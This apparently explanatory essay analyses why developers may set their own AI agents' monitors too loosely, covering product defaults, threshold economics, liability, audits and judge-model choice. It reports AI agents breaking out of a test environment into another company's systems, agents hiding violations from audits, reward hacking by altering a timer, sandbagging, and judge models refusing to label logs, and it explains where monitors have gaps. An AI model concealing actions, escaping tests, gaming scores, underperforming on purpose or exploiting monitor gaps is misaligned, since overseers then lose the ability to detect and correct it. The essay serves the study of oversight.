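# Conflicts of interest when developers configure the monitors of their own AI agents

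## What an agent's monitor does and who sets it up

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. An agent can take far more actions than a person could follow, so companies that run agents often use a second system, called a monitor, to check the agent's actions and allow, block or report them. Many monitors contain an AI model, called the judge model, which reads the agent's activity and scores it against a written policy.

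The company that builds or deploys an agent (the developer) usually also sets up its monitor. It picks the judge model, writes the policy and chooses the score at which the monitor steps in. Customers and third parties may depend on those choices without seeing them. The developer therefore has a conflict of interest, which is a standing incentive that can bias a judgement other people rely on.

### One action, from capture to outcome

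Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and a customer's message leads the agent to propose emailing a file of order records to an outside address. The proposal is a tool call, a structured request that names a program (here the email program) and the values to pass to it. Monitoring software between the agent and the program captures the call before it runs.

The software then assembles what the judge model will read. In the tool that Dreadnode's *Guard policy* documents, the judge receives the developer's rules, a filtered part of the agent's conversation, and the proposed call with its arguments. It answers allow or deny. A separate setting controls which part of the conversation the judge sees. If that part leaves out the customer's message, the judge has only the email itself to assess.

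Other products turn the answer into a number. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes a judge for tool calls with two default criteria, each carrying half the weight. One is whether the call stays within the application's permitted scope, and the other is whether its arguments contain dangerous values. Suppose the judge gives the shop's email 80 for scope, since the agent does handle order records, and 50 for arguments, since the address is unfamiliar. The overall score is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. Cloudera's default pass mark is between 70 and 75, depending on the judge, so the software blocks the email. With the same two scores, the email would go out if the developer lowered the pass mark to 60, or kept it at 70 and gave scope 70% of the weight, because 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71.

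The threshold is normally the score above which a monitor blocks an action or raises an alarm. Cloudera's scale gives safe actions high scores, so its threshold is the score below which the monitor does this.

Some monitors can ask a human operator instead of allowing or blocking an action themselves. DefenseClaw, a gateway from the network equipment company Cisco, screens agents' prompts and tool calls, and Cisco's *Policies* describes how it decides whether to allow, ask or deny. Pattern-matching rules check the text for things like the format of a secret access key. If the rules give no clear answer, a judge model also checks the text, if the operator has enabled one. By default, a high-severity finding leads to a denial and a medium-severity finding to a question for the operator. The operator can also write exceptions, which Cisco calls suppressions, that allow a known finding and log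 the reason.

Escalation is everything that happens after an alarm, which can include further filtering, human review and stopping the agent. In the shop's case, a person might look at the address, recognise the firm's accountant and release the email.

### Errors, and activity the monitor never sees

An action is harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

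| | The monitor flags it | The monitor does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | Catch | Miss |
| **Harmless action** | False alarm | Correct pass |

A stricter threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. Since harmful actions are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the catches. For example, if 100 of a million actions are harmful, a monitor that flags 80% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones produces 80 catches, 20 misses and about 1,000 false alarms, or more than twelve false alarms for every catch. Someone has to review those false alarms or decide to leave them unreviewed.

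A monitor can miss a harmful action because the judge scores it as safe or because the action never reaches the judge. The second kind of miss depends on coverage, the share of an agent's activity that the monitor sees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a coverage gap at OpenAI, which had reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitors that read the models' reasoning had not been running on the cybersecurity tests involved.

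The share of harmful actions that a person reviews is the product of coverage, detection and escalation. If a monitor sees half of an agent's activity, flags 80% of the harmful actions it sees, and later filters pass half of those flags to a person, then a person reviews 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, of the harmful actions. This calculation assumes that harm is spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity, which was not the case at OpenAI. A developer that publishes only the 80% gives an accurate detection rate but leaves out coverage and escalation.

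### Settings and defaults in two products

DefenseClaw and LiteLLM are useful examples because their documentation is public and detailed. LiteLLM is a gateway that routes a company's calls to AI models from various providers, and the company can attach checks, or guardrails, to that traffic. The DefenseClaw column below draws on Cisco's online configuration reference as of June 2026 and a May 2026 copy of Cisco's *Defaults*. The LiteLLM column draws on LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* and *Guardrails* as of November 2026. Defaults change between versions, so the table describes only those months.

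| Setting | DefenseClaw | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | No; a check runs on every request only if the operator says so |
| Records or blocks? | Records only, in the June reference; the setup in the May copy turns on blocking | The judge blocks by default; the operator can switch it to logging |
| Judge model | Off by default; the operator picks the model | Any chat model the operator can reach |
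| Threshold | A severity rank, which differs by profile | 80 out of 100; lower scores fail |
| If the check breaks down | The agent's action proceeds by default | The response goes through, with a warning in the log |

The two Cisco pages differ on the second row. Cisco's *defenseclaw setup guardrail*, an undated guide to the setup wizard, matches the June reference. Pressing Enter at the prompt selects "observe", the mode that logs findings and blocks nothing. Cisco recommends at least a week in that mode before an operator moves to blocking, which is sensible advice for any filter that could halt a company's work. But nothing forces the operator to make that move later. Cisco also says that leaving the judge off keeps cost predictable. A company could therefore install DefenseClaw, switch it on, accept the wizard's defaults and truthfully say that it monitors its agents, though the monitor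 would block nothing and no judge model would be running.

The profile names need the same care. DefenseClaw comes with three rule packs, called permissive, default and strict, and three matching policies that set thresholds. Cisco's *Rule packs*, in a copy from April 2026, counts 128 rules in each pack, but its text describes the strict pack as having extra rules and the permissive one as a subset. According to the May page, the packs differ in how tight their patterns are and how readily the judge is instructed to raise a finding, while the policies differ in how severe a finding must be before DefenseClaw acts on it.

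For example, one rule assigns commands that upload a file with the common tool curl a severity of "high", which is rank 3 on a scale where 4 is critical. The May page's default policy blocks from rank 4, so the monitor raises an alert but lets the upload proceed. The strict policy blocks from rank 2, so the upload stops. Cisco's undated *Tuning* gives 3 as the built-in blocking rank, which would also stop the upload. Different software versions may explain some of this discrepancy. Still, a customer who learns that a supplier runs "DefenseClaw on default settings" cannot tell from this whether the monitor would stop an upload of the customer's files.

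Cisco also sells its own scanning service, Cisco AI Defense, whose findings can feed into DefenseClaw. The operator decides how much weight to give them. Under the permissive policy, these findings are advisory and never lead to a block.

LiteLLM leaves still more to the operator. Its judge has no built-in definition of harm, so the operator writes the criteria and sets their weights. The sample in the documentation gives 60% of the weight to whether a response is helpful and correct and 40% to whether it is professional and polite. Those criteria would suit a check on a chatbot's quality, but a monitor that used them could pass a polite, helpful message that discloses a stranger's address.

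Operators of LiteLLM can also adjust what the checks cover. They can exclude the results of tool calls from many of the checks, and can limit a check to particular models or keys (the credentials that identify who is sending a request). Some of these controls require a paid licence, as does the one that stops individual teams inside a company from turning guardrails on and off. Without the licence, a person who finds the monitor a nuisance may be able to disable it.

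### Laboratories watching their own agents, and businesses selling them

Developers use monitors in two different settings. In one, an AI laboratory monitors agents that write code and run experiments on its own systems. The laboratory is the agent's developer, the model provider and the monitor vendor, and its employees are the users. Outside parties that may be harmed include other companies whose systems an agent can reach, as happened to Hugging Face.

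Here the monitoring mostly happens after the agent has acted. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an undated summary from an AI governance research organisation, monitor models review transcripts of the agents' actions, and human reviewers then judge what the monitors flag. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes such a pipeline in three stages: an automated monitor that can read the agent's reasoning, a stage that filters and summarises its alarms, and a small team that reviews a few tens of cases a week. Where the delay between an agent's action and human review is known, it is around 30 minutes, which is far too long to stop an agent from sending an email.

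According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which compiles figures Anthropic has published about its own pipeline, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of them. That is one flag in 2,000, and about one transcript in a million. Most flags are presumably false alarms, and the automated filter may pick the right 50. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because, as GovAI points out, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person.

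Outsiders know a laboratory's monitor settings only from what the laboratory publishes, and GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything on this kind of monitoring. Anthropic's disclosures can be quite specific. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' account of the company's 186-page document, reproduces the sampling rates. A monitor that reads both an agent's instructions and its output checks 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding set-ups, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second monitor, which reads only output, checks all the extended reasoning from the common set-ups. Both run on Anthropic's own models. For obvious security reasons, the company kept the details of some known weaknesses for an unredacted version, so readers of the public version have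 to trust the company about how serious they are.

The other setting is an online shop that offers an agent to its customers. Here different parties fill the roles. The shop is the developer, an AI company provides the model, and a firm like Cisco or LiteLLM supplies the monitor. The customers are the users, and the people outside are those who have never dealt with the shop but whose records, money or inboxes the agent can access.

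Only the shop sees the whole configuration. DefenseClaw stores it on the operator's own machine. A model provider whose model serves as LiteLLM's judge receives the criteria and the conversation with each call, but the gateway applies the threshold after the scores come back, so the provider doesn't need to know the threshold. When the judge blocks something, LiteLLM returns an error containing the score, the threshold and the judge's reasons. Successful responses carry a header naming the checks that ran. The shop's software receives all this information. The customer sees only what the shop chooses to display, and the stranger whose records were in the file sees none of it.

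### A bias that needs no bad faith

A person or company has a conflict of interest when others depend on its judgement and it has an interest of its own that tends to bias that judgement. The developer of an agent has this conflict in both settings. Others depend on how strictly it configures the monitor, but false alarms cost it money and take up its time, while some of the harm from misses falls on people outside the company. An agent that interferes with its own monitor is a separate problem, which lies in the agent's behaviour and would remain even if the developer's incentives were perfect.

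An engineer can weaken a monitor without intending any harm. Deleting a rule because it raised forty false alarms in a week is ordinary maintenance, and Cisco lists removing an overbroad rule among the normal ways to tune its product. But the engineer sees the false alarms every day and not the misses, which raise no alarm. An honest engineer responding to the false alarms may therefore loosen the monitor a little at a time, believing at each step that it has improved, and the resulting configuration file would look the same if the motive had been to save money.

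CEBE's *Conflict of Interest*, an encyclopedia entry on business ethics, makes the corresponding point about people, that being in a conflict of interest is not unethical but failing to do the right thing while in one can be. Its standard advice is to avoid the conflict or, failing that, to disclose it and, if possible, withdraw from the decision. A developer can hardly avoid configuring a monitor for an agent that nobody else runs. It can disclose the settings, but outsiders then need a way to confirm that those settings were in use, such as a signed statement from another party or from the hardware. It can also withdraw from part of the decision by letting someone else set the threshold, choose the judge model or pick the alarms that a person must read.

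## Why a developer may prefer a looser monitor

A monitor must flag each action or let it pass before anyone knows whether the action is harmful. At best, the judge model's score estimates the probability of harm, p. Whether a flag is worthwhile then depends on the losses from the two kinds of error. With a false alarm, the developer loses c in reviewers' time and delayed work. A miss causes total harm H, of which the developer bears a share a, between 0 and 1.

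### The developer's best threshold

An action is harmless with probability 1 − p, so a flag costs the developer (1 − p) × c on average. Letting the action through causes an average harm of p × H, of which the developer bears p × aH. A developer that minimises its own costs therefore flags the action when

p × aH > (1 − p) × c,

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + aH).

This is a standard problem in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* examines how to classify cases when different errors carry different penalties. The version here assumes that a flag prevents the harm and that a correct flag carries no penalty. Applying a penalty of c to every flag, correct or not, barely changes the results below unless a is very small.

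Suppose that a false alarm costs $20 and a miss does $10,000 of harm.

| Developer's share of the harm (a) | Cut-off for flagging | False alarms worth accepting to stop one harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.05 | 3.8% | 25 |
| 0.01 | 16.7% | 5 |

A developer that bears all the harm flags any action with more than about a 0.2% chance of being harmful. One that bears a twentieth of the harm flags an action only when the chance reaches about 3.8%, so actions with a chance of harm between those two figures go unflagged.

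If an agent takes 10,000 actions that each have a 2% chance of being harmful, on average 200 are harmful and 9,800 are not. Flagging them all would cost the developer 9,800 × $20 = $196,000 in false alarms. Letting them all through would cause $2 million of harm, but a developer with a = 0.05 would pay only $100,000 of that, so it saves $96,000 by not flagging them. Other people bear the remaining $1.9 million. In the shop from the previous section, these people include the strangers whose order records the agent emailed to the wrong address.

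Few developers will write this calculation down, and a score of 80 out of 100 can't be treated as a probability of harm until someone has checked how often actions with that score are harmful. But the developer still bears the costs, through its budget and the complaints it receives. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that act on users' accounts, reaches a similar result for investment in safety. In the model, the agent maker's private payoff includes only a fraction of the benefit of reducing risk, unless payments between the parties, liability rules or certification requirements make up the difference.

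### What changes the developer's share

Liability is the most direct way to make a developer bear more of the harm its agents cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the usual economic view of accident law, in which the loss should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and a party with no exposure invests too little in prevention. It argues that current rules fit agents badly. A contract can divide a loss between the agent's deployer and the model's provider, but the injured person is usually not a party to it.

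European law on this point is about to change, but only for some kinds of harm. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company counts as a manufacturer under the directive if it develops an agent or sells one under its own brand. The company is then liable, even without fault, when a defect injures someone, causes psychological harm or destroys personal data. The directive does not cover lost money. It also does not help companies to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*, so a business in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis. A leak of order records would seem to fall outside the directive too, because it destroys nothing, although data protection law may apply. The EU withdrew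 a separate proposal on AI liability, and Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers are divided over whether to revive such rules.

In US negligence cases, developers may argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular way an agent caused an injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article on such cases, argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility.

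Even a developer with a clear legal duty to pay can pay only what it has. A developer with $500,000 in assets that causes $10 million of harm can cover at most a twentieth of it, so its *a* cannot exceed 0.05. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to strong evidence from environmental cases that being judgment-proof weakens incentives to take care. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan pair this problem with the "disappearing defendant", an injurer whom nobody brings to court. Agents may make the second problem worse, since the people behind an agent can be hard to locate or outside the court's jurisdiction, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out.

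The chance of being found out has the same effect. If victims can trace only one incident in twenty to the developer, a is again 0.05, even for a rich company that the law holds fully liable. The developer has some influence over that chance, because its own logs are often the best record of what the agent did, and a loose monitor adds fewer alarms to them. A regulator can avoid this problem by fining a company for the weak monitor itself, before anyone traces a harm to it, as regulators have done with banks.

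Reputation raises *a* when customers learn of an incident and blame the company responsible, but sometimes they blame the whole industry. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase said it was blocking outside AI agents from its customers' accounts (Hong 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A ban like that hurts every agent developer, however carefully it monitors its agents, so it gives each of them little reason to monitor better. People may also blame no company at all. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing the Hugging Face breach as agents "going rogue", because this obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it.

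Finally, a developer's incentive to monitor its agents depends on who bears the harm. An AI laboratory whose agent deletes a week of the laboratory's own experiments bears nearly all the loss. If the same agent breaks into another company's servers, much of the loss falls on that company. The laboratory therefore has good reason to monitor its own code closely and less reason to watch what its agents send to the outside world.

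### The case that developers monitor well enough

The strongest counterargument is based on competition. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several rival businesses, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. The chatbot sometimes causes an accident, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, which costs the agency money through a damaged reputation or a regulatory penalty. Each agency can pay for more safety training to make accidents rarer.

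In this model, the competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that cuts its accident costs can win business from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. The model provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of what its safety work saves the agencies.

That is a good reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety, but the model includes only the costs that the agencies bear. The agencies therefore don't take into account harm to a stranger who never deals with them and never finds out which company's agent was responsible. They can spend more than would maximise industry profit and still spend too little to protect outsiders. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

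A developer that expects to face a major incident also has a practical reason to catch problems early, because serious misses are expensive to clean up. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help them examine about 1,300 agent transcripts and some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

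A stricter monitor is also not always better. Even with a = 1, the best cut-off in the example is 0.2%, not zero. Below that, the burden of extra false alarms outweighs the harm prevented. When the number of reviewers is fixed, each extra alarm also takes attention from the others. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to monitor a firm. In this model, when there are too few people to review what the AI flags, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection, and a partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence. Developers with their own review teams face the same constraint.

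Users also bear part of the cost of false alarms, because the agent stops in the middle of their work. A developer that bore only 5% of both costs ($1 of each false alarm and $500 of each miss) would choose a cut-off of 1 / (1 + 500), or 0.2%, the same as if it bore both in full. So a developer that bears a small share of the harm has reason to loosen the monitor only if it bears a larger share of the false-alarm cost. This will often be the case, because a user whose agent has stopped knows whom to complain to, while a stranger whose records have leaked may not know about the leak.

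These factors make it hard for an outsider to tell why a developer chose a loose threshold. Suppose a developer flags actions that have more than about a 2% chance of being harmful, and each miss does $10,000 of harm. That threshold fits a developer that bears all the harm and whose false alarms cost an unusually high $200 each, because every one halts an engineer's work for hours. It also fits a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm and whose false alarms cost $20 each.

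### Deliberate choice, motivated reasoning and drift

In the simplest case, a developer chooses a loose monitor deliberately. Someone at the company knows that the harm a stricter setting would prevent outweighs its drawbacks, but picks the looser setting because most of that harm falls on people outside the company. The decision may leave evidence, such as a memo comparing the options.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports the answer one wants. The quantities in the formula are all uncertain, and the people who estimate them often work for the company that has to pay for the alarms. Suppose a team intends to act as if a = 1, but puts the cost of a false alarm at $30 instead of $20 and the harm of a miss at $5,000 instead of $10,000. Both figures are defensible, and the team would probably defend them sincerely. Together they raise the cut-off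 from 0.2% to 0.6%, so actions three times as likely to be harmful now pass without a flag.

In drift, described in the previous section, an engineer loosens the monitor slightly after each complaint about a false alarm. If each complaint raises the cut-off by a tenth of its current value, 31 complaints take it from 0.2% to 3.8%. A developer with a = 0.05 would have set it there on purpose, but none of the 31 changes would have looked important. Drift can happen even at a company that would bear the full loss from every miss.

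Deliberate choice, drift and motivated reasoning call for different remedies. Raising liability should work best against deliberate choice, since it changes the consequences the developer is weighing. It helps less with drift, where the engineer isn't weighing consequences. To counter drift, the developer needs regular evidence of misses, for instance from staged attacks, and a rule that someone compares the current settings with last year's, not just last week's. Against motivated reasoning, it would help if the estimates came from people who don't bear the burden of the alarms.

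Economists use the term moral hazard for taking risks when the harm would fall partly on others. An article from United Nations University notes that the problem can get worse when one party knows more than the other.

### Competition when customers cannot see the settings

Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and one spends an extra $3 per customer each month on a strict monitor. Its customers would pay $5 more for that protection if they could confirm it was there. But both companies truthfully advertise that they monitor their agents, and customers can't tell which monitor is stricter, so they won't pay extra to either. If the company with the strict monitor raises its price to cover the cost, it loses customers to its rival. That leaves it to accept a smaller profit or loosen the monitor.

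Economists call this adverse selection. When buyers cannot observe quality, the sellers who pay for it tend to leave the market or stop paying. This can happen even if no one prefers unsafe agents. In the example, customers value the strict monitor at more than it costs, but the market still fails to supply it.

It takes years to tell careful developers from careless ones by their track records. If a careful developer has a serious public incident once in twenty years on average and a careless one once in five, about 90% of careful developers and 67% of careless ones will have a clean record after two years. A clean record over that period is therefore weak evidence that a developer is careful. Most companies have run agents for no longer than that, and the products change every few months, so much of the record covers older versions.

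Agents also make an existing information problem worse. Stocker and Lehr (2025) argue in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that an agent acting for a user may also reflect the aims of "shadow principals", such as its developer or advertisers, and that users still know less than these parties do. Monitor settings are a good example, because the developer chooses the threshold and the user has to accept it.

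Liability insurance could discourage loose monitoring if insurers can see the monitor's settings, because they could then charge careless developers more. Making it compulsory would also reach developers too poor to pay damages, who have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory liability insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how much care a party takes, and to dilute them when insurers cannot. An insurer that cannot tell a strict monitor from a loose one has to charge both developers the same premium, while still covering the careless developer's losses.

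If outsiders could verify the settings, the same competition could favour the careful company and let it charge its $5. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole jurisdictions, that safety can become a commercial advantage where agents are verifiable and liability is clear.

### More audits, better concealment

Outside audits can reveal hidden settings, but they can also change the behaviour they are meant to examine. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model how this happens when a developer audits its own agent. The agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much effort to spend hiding it. The developer decides how often to audit and how large a penalty to write into the agent's training objective.

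Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer audits 3% of tasks and an agent caught in a violation loses 100 points. An agent that commits a violation openly then loses 3 points on average. The agent can instead hide the violation, which takes effort equivalent to losing 3 points and cuts the chance that an audit finds it from 100% to 20%. The expected loss is then 3 + 0.03 × 0.2 × 100 = 3.6 points, so the agent does not hide the violation. Agents that gain more than 3 points from a violation commit it openly, and the audits catch 3% of these violations.

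Now the developer raises the audit rate to 10%. An open violation loses an agent 10 points on average, and a hidden one loses it 3 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 5. The extra audits deter agents that stand to gain between 3 and 5 points. Agents with more to gain keep violating but hide it, and the audits catch only 2% of their violations. Anyone who looked only at this catch rate might conclude that detection had got worse or that the remaining agents were behaving better.

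Gans and Holden show that rare random audits can still deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the developer can increase the penalty beyond the loss of the task's reward. In the example, with a penalty of 10,000 points and audits of only 1% of tasks, an agent that hid a violation would expect to lose 3 + 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 23 points, and a larger penalty would increase that loss. But if 3 points of effort erased the evidence completely, the agent would lose only those 3 points, whatever the penalty or the audit rate. The developer would then have to protect the evidence, make concealment harder, or reduce what the agent gains from a violation, for instance by giving credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution.

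Their account of the Hugging Face breach follows from these conditions. The agents expected OpenAI to check how they had obtained their answers, and they kept attacking other systems partly to defeat that check, but OpenAI's grader did not perform one. The worst penalty the agents anticipated was disqualification, which would have lost them only the credit for the task, and they would have earned no credit by stopping either. The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. On this analysis, the conditions that failed were the size of the penalty and the fixing of the grader in advance, both of which were OpenAI's choices. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, rightly adds that the model gives a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate.

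### From an audited agent to an audited firm

The same reasoning applies when an outsider audits a developer's monitor. The violation is running a looser monitor than the developer declared, and the developer might conceal it by tightening the settings for the week of the inspection or handing over unrepresentative logs. More frequent audits would persuade some developers to keep to their declared settings and give the others more reason to hide violations. The logs are a particular worry because the company under audit usually keeps them. Technology may also help the firm as well as the auditor. In the model by Jin and colleagues, the regulator has to monitor more to deter a firm that can use AI to adapt more cheaply.

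Rare audits with enormous penalties are a poor model for regulating companies. A developer writes its agent's objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes, but an auditor cannot rewrite a company's objective, and the company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by running a loose monitor and could pay a fine of at most $10 million. The fine removes the incentive only if the company has at least a 10% chance of being caught each year. A $1 billion fine would lower that threshold to 0.1%, but the company could not pay it. A company can also leave a market if it finds the audits too harsh.

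In other respects, firms may be easier to deter than agents. Gans and Holden point out that an agent can conceal its actions at no expense to itself when it uses the developer's resources. A company pays for its own concealment and usually needs several employees to take part, any of whom might report it. Those employees may also face personal legal penalties that have no equivalent for an agent.

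The model does not describe drift, because it applies only to a party that knows it is breaking the rules. An engineer who has loosened a monitor in response to one complaint after another may think it works well, and the threat of an audit then gives the engineer no reason to change it. An audit could still help if it showed the engineer how many harmful actions the monitor has been missing.

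## Choosing the judge model and writing its policy

A developer can loosen a monitor without changing its threshold, either by picking a judge model that misses more harmful actions or by writing a policy that counts fewer actions as harmful. Neither choice has to look like it weakens the monitor, and the judge that misses more harmful actions may even score better on the most prominently reported metric.

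### The more accurate judge may catch less

Suppose a developer gives two judge models the same policy and tests them on 1,000 transcripts of agents' work, 50 of which contain a harmful action.

| | Judge A | Judge B | A monitor that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts caught (of 50) | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged (of 950) | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | 900 | 960 | 950 |
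| Accuracy | 90% | 96% | 95% |

The developer can truthfully advertise B as the more accurate judge, although B misses 35 harmful transcripts and A misses five. Accuracy gives every verdict the same weight, and 95% of the transcripts are harmless, so a judge that never raised an alarm would score 95%, only one percentage point below B.

At the costs used in the previous section ($20 for a false alarm, $10,000 for a miss), A's errors cost $51,900 in total and B's cost $350,100. B is cheaper for a developer only if the developer bears less than 0.6% of the harm, so even one that bears a small share should want A. If a miss does $1,000 of harm instead, B is cheaper for any developer that bears less than 6%.

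A developer could also have an honest reason to prefer B, because A flags a tenth of all harmless transcripts and real traffic contains far fewer harmful actions than most test sets. In the first section's example of a million actions, 100 of them harmful, A would catch 90 harmful actions and raise about 100,000 false alarms, while B would catch 30 and raise about 5,300. Few companies could review that many alarms from A, although a different threshold might make it usable. To compare the judges, a customer needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and an estimate of how common harm is in the traffic the judge will read.

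### Capability and cost

Judge models vary widely in how much misbehavior they miss. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compared models as monitors, mostly ones costing less than $10 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes), because monitoring at scale is expensive. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Commercial models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed much less than most of the open-source ones. Of two versions of the same small Qwen model, the one that reasons before answering missed much less. A developer that swaps one cheap judge for another could therefore miss several times as much misbehavior without changing its policy or public statements.

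Companies can limit the cost by monitoring in several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. If only the cases flagged by the cheap layers reach the expensive ones, the system can't catch anything the cheap layers miss.

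METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested judges on transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. It used the same prompt to have a range of OpenAI and Anthropic models score transcripts from 0 to 10 for reward hacking (getting a good score on a task by cheating) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

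Some of the missed cheating was obvious. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster instead altered the clock, so that the scoring software measured a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 for cheating, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

Hall and Thompson reran the test in October 2026 with two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at 98%. METR's best judge had caught 87% a year earlier, but METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and warned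 that its estimates were noisy, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

The sandbagging figure deserves more caution because it comes from staged cases. METR had found few natural ones, so it instructed a model to sabotage its tasks and then edited mentions of the instruction out of the model's reasoning. These cases are often obvious. A judge that catches 80% of them might catch a much smaller share of the sabotage by an agent that is good at looking incompetent.

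According to OpenTools, the study found about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio would fit a 98% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate if about 3% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour. Misbehaviour is probably much rarer in real traffic, so there would be far more false alarms for each real catch. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

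Hall and Thompson found that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs at all. They suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results stayed comparable. A developer that upgraded its judge without repeating its tests could run into the same refusals. If its gateway lets actions proceed when a check fails, as the two products in the first section do by default, the upgrade could leave the agent with no effective monitor.

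### The prompt and what the judge reads

The wording of the judge's instructions can change its labels even when the model stays the same. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to label nearly 2.5 million chatbot responses under three versions of a prompt, with labels such as whether the chatbot had complied, refused or asked for clarification. All three versions produced the same label for 75.1% of the responses. Even those labels could be wrong, because the test measured consistency, not agreement with people. A larger model might be more consistent.

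METR's single prompt probably affected its results too. Its Claude-based judges did rather poorly, and METR suspects this was because nobody had adapted the prompt to them. A developer can exploit this effect without falsifying anything. If it spends a month refining the prompt for the judge it already prefers, then tests the alternatives with the same prompt, its preferred judge will probably win.

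Developers also decide whether the judge sees the agent's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before acting. When METR hid this reasoning, the judges became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging but hardly worse at detecting reward hacking, although few of the reward-hacking transcripts had visible reasoning to begin with. This makes sense because reward hacking usually shows in the agent's code, while a deliberately wrong answer may look exactly like an honest failure.

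However, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when shown less information, and it adapts their method of extracting the relevant parts of a transcript before evaluating them. A developer that withholds the reasoning from its judge could therefore be following good research or saving money on input. Outsiders could tell which from the developer's own tests, if it ran them separately for each kind of harm and published the results.

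IT Brief Australia reports that for standard internal coding work, OpenAI's monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. But according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real traffic. Nobody has labelled that traffic, so a developer has to estimate how many cases the monitor misses from staged attacks and past incidents.

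### How far judges disagree

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had four judge models assess complete records of what agents did. Agreement between pairs of judges was mostly above 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. A separate check that looked only for dangerous tool calls agreed with the judges slightly less, at about 0.81 to 0.85. The judges could still agree on a wrong verdict if they share a blind spot.

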